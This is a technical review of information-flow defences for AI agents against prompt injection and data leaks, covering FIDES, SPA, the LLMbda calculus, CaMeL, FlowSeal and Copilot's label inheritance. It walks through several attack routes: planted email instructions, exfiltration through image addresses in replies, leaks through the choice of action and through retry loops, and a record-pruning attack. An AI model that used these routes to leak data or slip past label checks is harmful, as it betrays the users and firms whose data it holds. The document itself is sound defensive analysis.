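| Email a summary to Chen | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Delete the project note | Blocks it | Allows it, because nothing is sent |

The confidentiality rule limits the effect of an injection without preventing it. If the firm used only this rule, instructions in Chen's email could not make the assistant email the board's figures to Chen, but they could make it delete the project note or send Ben a false summary.

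If only the rule for consequential actions applies, the assistant can still send Chen the board paper, as long as it has read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues argue that one can assume such a disclosure was intentional, since no outsider could have prompted it. This is reasonable if Ana asked for the paper to be sent, but not if the model misunderstood her. Using both rules guards against mistakes as well as attacks, but then Ana can't use the assistant to send Chen the paper.

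### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Suppose Ana asks the agent to send Ben a summary of Chen's email. If the agent adds the email to its conversation, everything that follows is untrusted, and the rule for consequential actions blocks most useful work. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email away from the planner, the model that chooses the tools.

1. The planner calls the tool that fetches the email. FIDES stores the text in a variable, a named slot in memory, and gives the planner only the name.
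2. The planner asks a separate, quarantined model to summarise the contents of that variable. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. FIDES stores its summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner calls the tool for sending email, with Ben as the recipient and the second variable as the message. FIDES inserts the summary only when it runs the tool.

The planner has read nothing Chen wrote, so its choices of tool and recipient are trusted. The message is untrusted, so the strict form of the rule would block it. A firm can relax the rule for this tool to require a trusted recipient but not a trusted message. Instructions in the email could still produce an empty or false summary, but they couldn't redirect the summary to someone else or start another action.

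Willison proposed the quarantined model in 2023. FIDES uses variables more sparingly, hiding a result in one only if adding the result to the conversation would make the conversation's label stricter. The planner can therefore read trusted parts of a result directly, such as a date the mail server recorded, while the email's body stays hidden.

The planner sometimes has to know what a hidden text contains. For example, when Ana asks the assistant to book a meeting with Ben if Chen reports a delay, the planner has to find out whether Chen has reported one. In FIDES, it can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one option from a list. The software enforces this by restricting which tokens the model can produce, so the planner reads a single word with no room for an instruction.

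FIDES records the type of an answer along with its label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no and 3 bits for a list of eight, while free text has no such limit.

A single yes-or-no answer can still do a lot of harm if it triggers a serious action. If Ana tells the assistant to pay the invoice once Chen confirms delivery, an attacker needs only a false "yes" to get the payment made. Twenty such answers can also distinguish more than a million values, enough to identify any six-digit budget figure. A firm could reasonably accept yes-or-no answers for booking meetings but reject them for payments.

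### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and workplace chat on Slack. The benchmark also has 36 tasks that an attacker tries to get the agent to carry out by planting instructions in text the agent reads. The researchers compared FIDES with a basic planner, which adds every tool result directly to the conversation.

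With GPT-4o and no rules in force, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the rules in force, none succeeded against either. The rules were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hiding text let the agent complete more tasks under them.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Model and planner | Rules off | Rules on |
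|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic planner | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1, basic planner | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| o1, FIDES | 77.6% | 60.8% |

The paper's headline figures are differences in percentage points between entries in this table. When both planners had to obey the rules, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1. The reported 6.3-point drop in task completion is for o1 with the rules off for both planners. With GPT-4o, the drop was 23.7 points.

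For a firm that now runs an unprotected agent, the relevant comparison is between the basic planner with the rules off and FIDES with the rules on. The drop was about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model, and o1 made these mistakes less often. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

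The perfect security result also depended on favourable labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tests left out the fixed output types because few of the tasks needed them.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted 20 successful attacks against the basic planner and 3 against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues checked these by hand and excluded them. In some cases the rules had blocked the action, and in others they permitted it because it leaked nothing. Other excluded attacks only changed the wording of an answer, for instance by making the agent recommend a place the attacker had chosen. For a system that answers questions, a slanted answer is one of the main harms, and the FIDES rules are not designed to prevent it. The rules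 do leave the text labeled as untrusted, and the application can show that label to the user.

### Leaks through the reply

By default, FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. EchoLeak worked through a reply, because the victim's browser loaded an image from an address that contained the stolen data. A similar attack could get past the default version of FIDES:

1. Ana asks how Project Heron is going. FIDES hides Chen's email from the planner, which asks the quarantined model to summarise the email and the board paper together.
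2. An instruction in the email makes the quarantined model put the budget into the address of an image.
3. The planner includes the summary in its reply without reading it. No tool has been called since the summary was written, so FIDES doesn't check the label.
4. Ana's browser loads the image and sends the budget to the attacker's server.

Costa and colleagues note that a developer can apply the rules to every action the planner chooses, including the final reply. Checking the reply is necessary here but not sufficient. If the software counts Ana as the only recipient, the confidentiality rule allows the reply, because Ana may read the board paper. The software also has to count anyone the display could send data to. If the browser will load an image from an outside server, R includes whoever runs that server, and the rule blocks the reply.

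Alternatively, the application could show outside addresses as plain text and never load them, so that Ana is the only recipient. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES blocked outgoing messages that contained untrusted links, and a developer could extend that rule to replies. The rule would have to cover every way of writing a link, since EchoLeak used one that Microsoft's filter missed.

The 2026 system SPA, by Girrens and Wang, does check replies. It treats the display as a destination with a maximum sensitivity and a minimum integrity, replaces any item outside these limits with a redaction marker, and shows the user the rest. In Project Heron, Ana needs to see both Chen's news, which is untrusted, and the board's figures, which are secret. A display that accepts both labels must also accept their join, untrusted and secret, which is the label of the leaking summary in the example. The firm would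 therefore need another rule for items with that combined label, such as removing all their links.

The quarantined model could also process each document separately, so that when it reads Chen's email it has no budget figure to put into an address. But the planner would have to combine the two summaries without letting any model read both, so the assistant couldn't explain how Chen's delay affects the board's plan.

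### Labels that only get stricter

Suppose Ana wants to tell Chen that the firm accepts a June delivery. The message contains nothing secret, but if the model has read the board paper, only Ana and Ben may read what it writes, so the confidentiality rule blocks the email. In a long conversation, the labels build up until the assistant can do very little.

Ana could start a new conversation without the board paper. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by other researchers that identifies which earlier messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so that the answer can have a less strict label. The software could also ask Ana to approve the email, but frequent requests lead to what Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, when people stop reading what they approve.

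Girrens and Wang used SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to measure the drawbacks of strict labels. SPA's planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never receives the tools' results, so planted text can't change the plan. The researchers ran 949 AgentDojo attacks with the label checks off, then on.

| SPA on AgentDojo | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% |
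| Tasks completed without an attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |

The label checks stopped four more attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Their benefit looks small in this test partly because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of the attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test only weakly covers attacks in which injected text is stored and affects a later request, which SPA was designed to prevent. SPA stores each result with its label, so an untrusted invoice that the agent retrieves on Monday is still labeled untrusted if the agent uses it on Tuesday.

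In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, SPA can stop the agent from paying the attacker because the account number comes from an untrusted document. It would also stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice for the same reason. They suggest endorsement, which means raising the integrity of a value after an explicit check. For instance, software could compare the account number with the firm's supplier records and mark it as trusted if it matches.

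Label checks appear to reduce task completion less in another recent system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They built an agent with it and ran the agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the label checks always on. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier defence that also uses a quarantined model, did with its checks off. Turning on CaMeL's checks halved the number of tasks it completed. These results cover only one of AgentDojo's four settings, so they don't show whether the approach would do as well on office work.

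Every system of this kind needs some exceptions, and Garby and colleagues want reviewers to be able to find them. In FIDES, a yes-or-no answer can pass a rule because of its type, and a reviewer of a particular run can't tell whether that was an intended exception or a leak. In the LLMbda calculus, a program must use an explicit command to raise a value's integrity. Garby and colleagues proved that doing so does not weaken the protection of secrets.

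### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it. Suppose Ana tells the agent to ask Chen for a second quote if the board's budget is above £1 million. The email doesn't mention the budget, but if Chen knows about the instruction, receiving the email reveals that the budget is above £1 million.

FIDES doesn't prevent this. Its guarantee, known as explicit secrecy, covers the direct flow of data into a message or file but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid the agent from doing anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. SPA is stricter and gives every action that depends on a condition the label of the data in that condition. The request for a quote would have the board paper's label, so SPA would not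 send it to Chen.

This kind of tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues give an example from CaMeL, which also tries to track conditions. In simplified form, a program starts with a public note that an account balance is high and changes the note only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret. The note stays public even though it now reveals the balance, and a later step can act on it by sending an email.

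If a rule blocks an action only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can see whether the action was blocked learns one bit of information about the secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL runs inside an ordinary retry loop that CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could in principle test a different bit on each attempt and recover the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues address such gaps with computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover every program in their language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They also verified the software that calls the model. Like most guarantees of this type, theirs leaves out what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that the labels and rules are right, so the two successful attacks don't contradict it. A rule can allow a harmful action even if the software tracks every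 label correctly.

An agent can also reveal private data by leaving it unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who gives an assistant a list of true and invented personal records and asks it to remove the errors. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but the entries that remain are the true ones. The attack got past several defences that rely on the model to recognise requests for private information, because the model treated the task as ordinary office work.

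FlowSeal intercepts every attempt to write or share something externally. It tracks which protected records the assistant has read. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares those records with the proposed output and returns only "safe" or "blocked". In tests against eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

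The separate model makes FlowSeal more flexible than a rule based only on labels. For example, it could let through Ana's message about the June delivery if the board paper didn't mention the date. But the separate model can make mistakes, and Shim and colleagues did not design FlowSeal to withstand prompt injection. They also criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model. This seems to be a misunderstanding, since in the design Costa and colleagues published, software outside the language model checks each tool call.

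### Wrong labels at the start

Label propagation carries wrong labels forward along with correct ones. For example, if Ben forwards Chen's email to Ana, software that labels messages by the sender's domain marks it as trusted because it came from Ben's domain, so FIDES lets the planner read it directly. If Chen's text contains an instruction, the planner may follow it, and the rule for consequential actions will allow the resulting action because every label is "trusted".

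The list of people who may read a document can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, but they note that people may have shared it more widely, in which case the rule is too strict. The rule is too lax if someone leaves Ben's project and the firm doesn't remove them from the board paper's list of readers.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a firm could run untrusted documents through an injection detector and mark those that pass as trusted. This would restore some of the lost usefulness, but they warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's detector, so a system that used the detector this way would have treated the email as trusted everywhere.

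SPA also depends on its settings. For each tool, someone has to decide how sensitive the information sent to it may be and how trustworthy its inputs must be. Girrens and Wang note that a mistake in these settings can block safe work or allow an attack. A firm with hundreds of tools has many such settings to keep up to date.

### How files made by Copilot inherit labels

Microsoft 365 Copilot propagates labels in a much simpler way. Since a release on 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates inherit the highest sensitivity label among the data used to create them. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) and Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026) both report this from Microsoft's release notes. If Copilot can't apply the label, it notifies the user.

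Copilot in Word has passed on labels since early 2024, before the July release. A Microsoft training page describes the same rule for Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. In its example, a proposal that draws on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief becomes Highly Confidential. Microsoft also documents label inheritance for new content made with Cowork.

Kusenberg, a consultant, tested the feature with invented company acquisition data. Copilot turned a conversation marked Highly Confidential into a Word report, which had that label when Kusenberg opened it, although nobody had chosen one. Kusenberg warns against relying on the label shown beside a chat reply, which only informs the user, or on Copilot's statement that the file has kept its classification. The label in the file itself is the one that other Purview controls can act on.

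An inherited label can replace a lower one, even one that a person chose, but never a higher one. The labels that Purview normally applies automatically can't replace a label that a person chose. According to Microsoft, when Copilot adds text to an existing file and can't apply the inherited label, it leaves the text out. Copilot may be unable to apply the label if the file is read-only or the user doesn't have access to that label. Leaving the text out is safer because a secret could otherwise end up in a file with too low a label.

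Inheritance works only for labels that Copilot recognises, which excludes those on teams, sites, chats and meetings. If none of the sources has a label, the output inherits none. Combined sources can also be more sensitive than any one of them. For example, a list of names and a list of salaries can be harmless until someone joins them. Purview treats an inherited label as automatically applied, according to the practitioner's blog post *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, so an automatic labelling policy may still be able to replace it with a higher one.

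When labels limit who can open a file, taking the highest label can also admit people whom the join would exclude. Suppose one label admits only finance staff and a lower one admits only lawyers. A report that draws on both kinds of file gets the finance label, so finance staff can read material from legal files they aren't allowed to open. The join would admit only people in both groups.

Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, has a related gap. Microsoft says the agent checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel. If Ana asks about the board paper in a channel that includes an engineer, the engineer can read the answer. The confidentiality rule in FIDES would block that reply if the software counted everyone in the channel as a recipient. Channel Agent instead warns the person who asks, and administrators can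 turn it off.

Copilot's inherited label records only sensitivity, not whether untrusted text influenced the file. If Ana has Copilot write a report from the board paper and Chen's email, the report becomes Highly Confidential, but its label doesn't show that Chen wrote some of the source text. A report based on the email and the project note might be labelled General. Once Ana saves it on the project site, it looks like an employee's document, and an assistant could retrieve it despite a rule against outside text. To prevent that, the file would also have to inherit an integrity label marking it as untrusted because of Chen's email.
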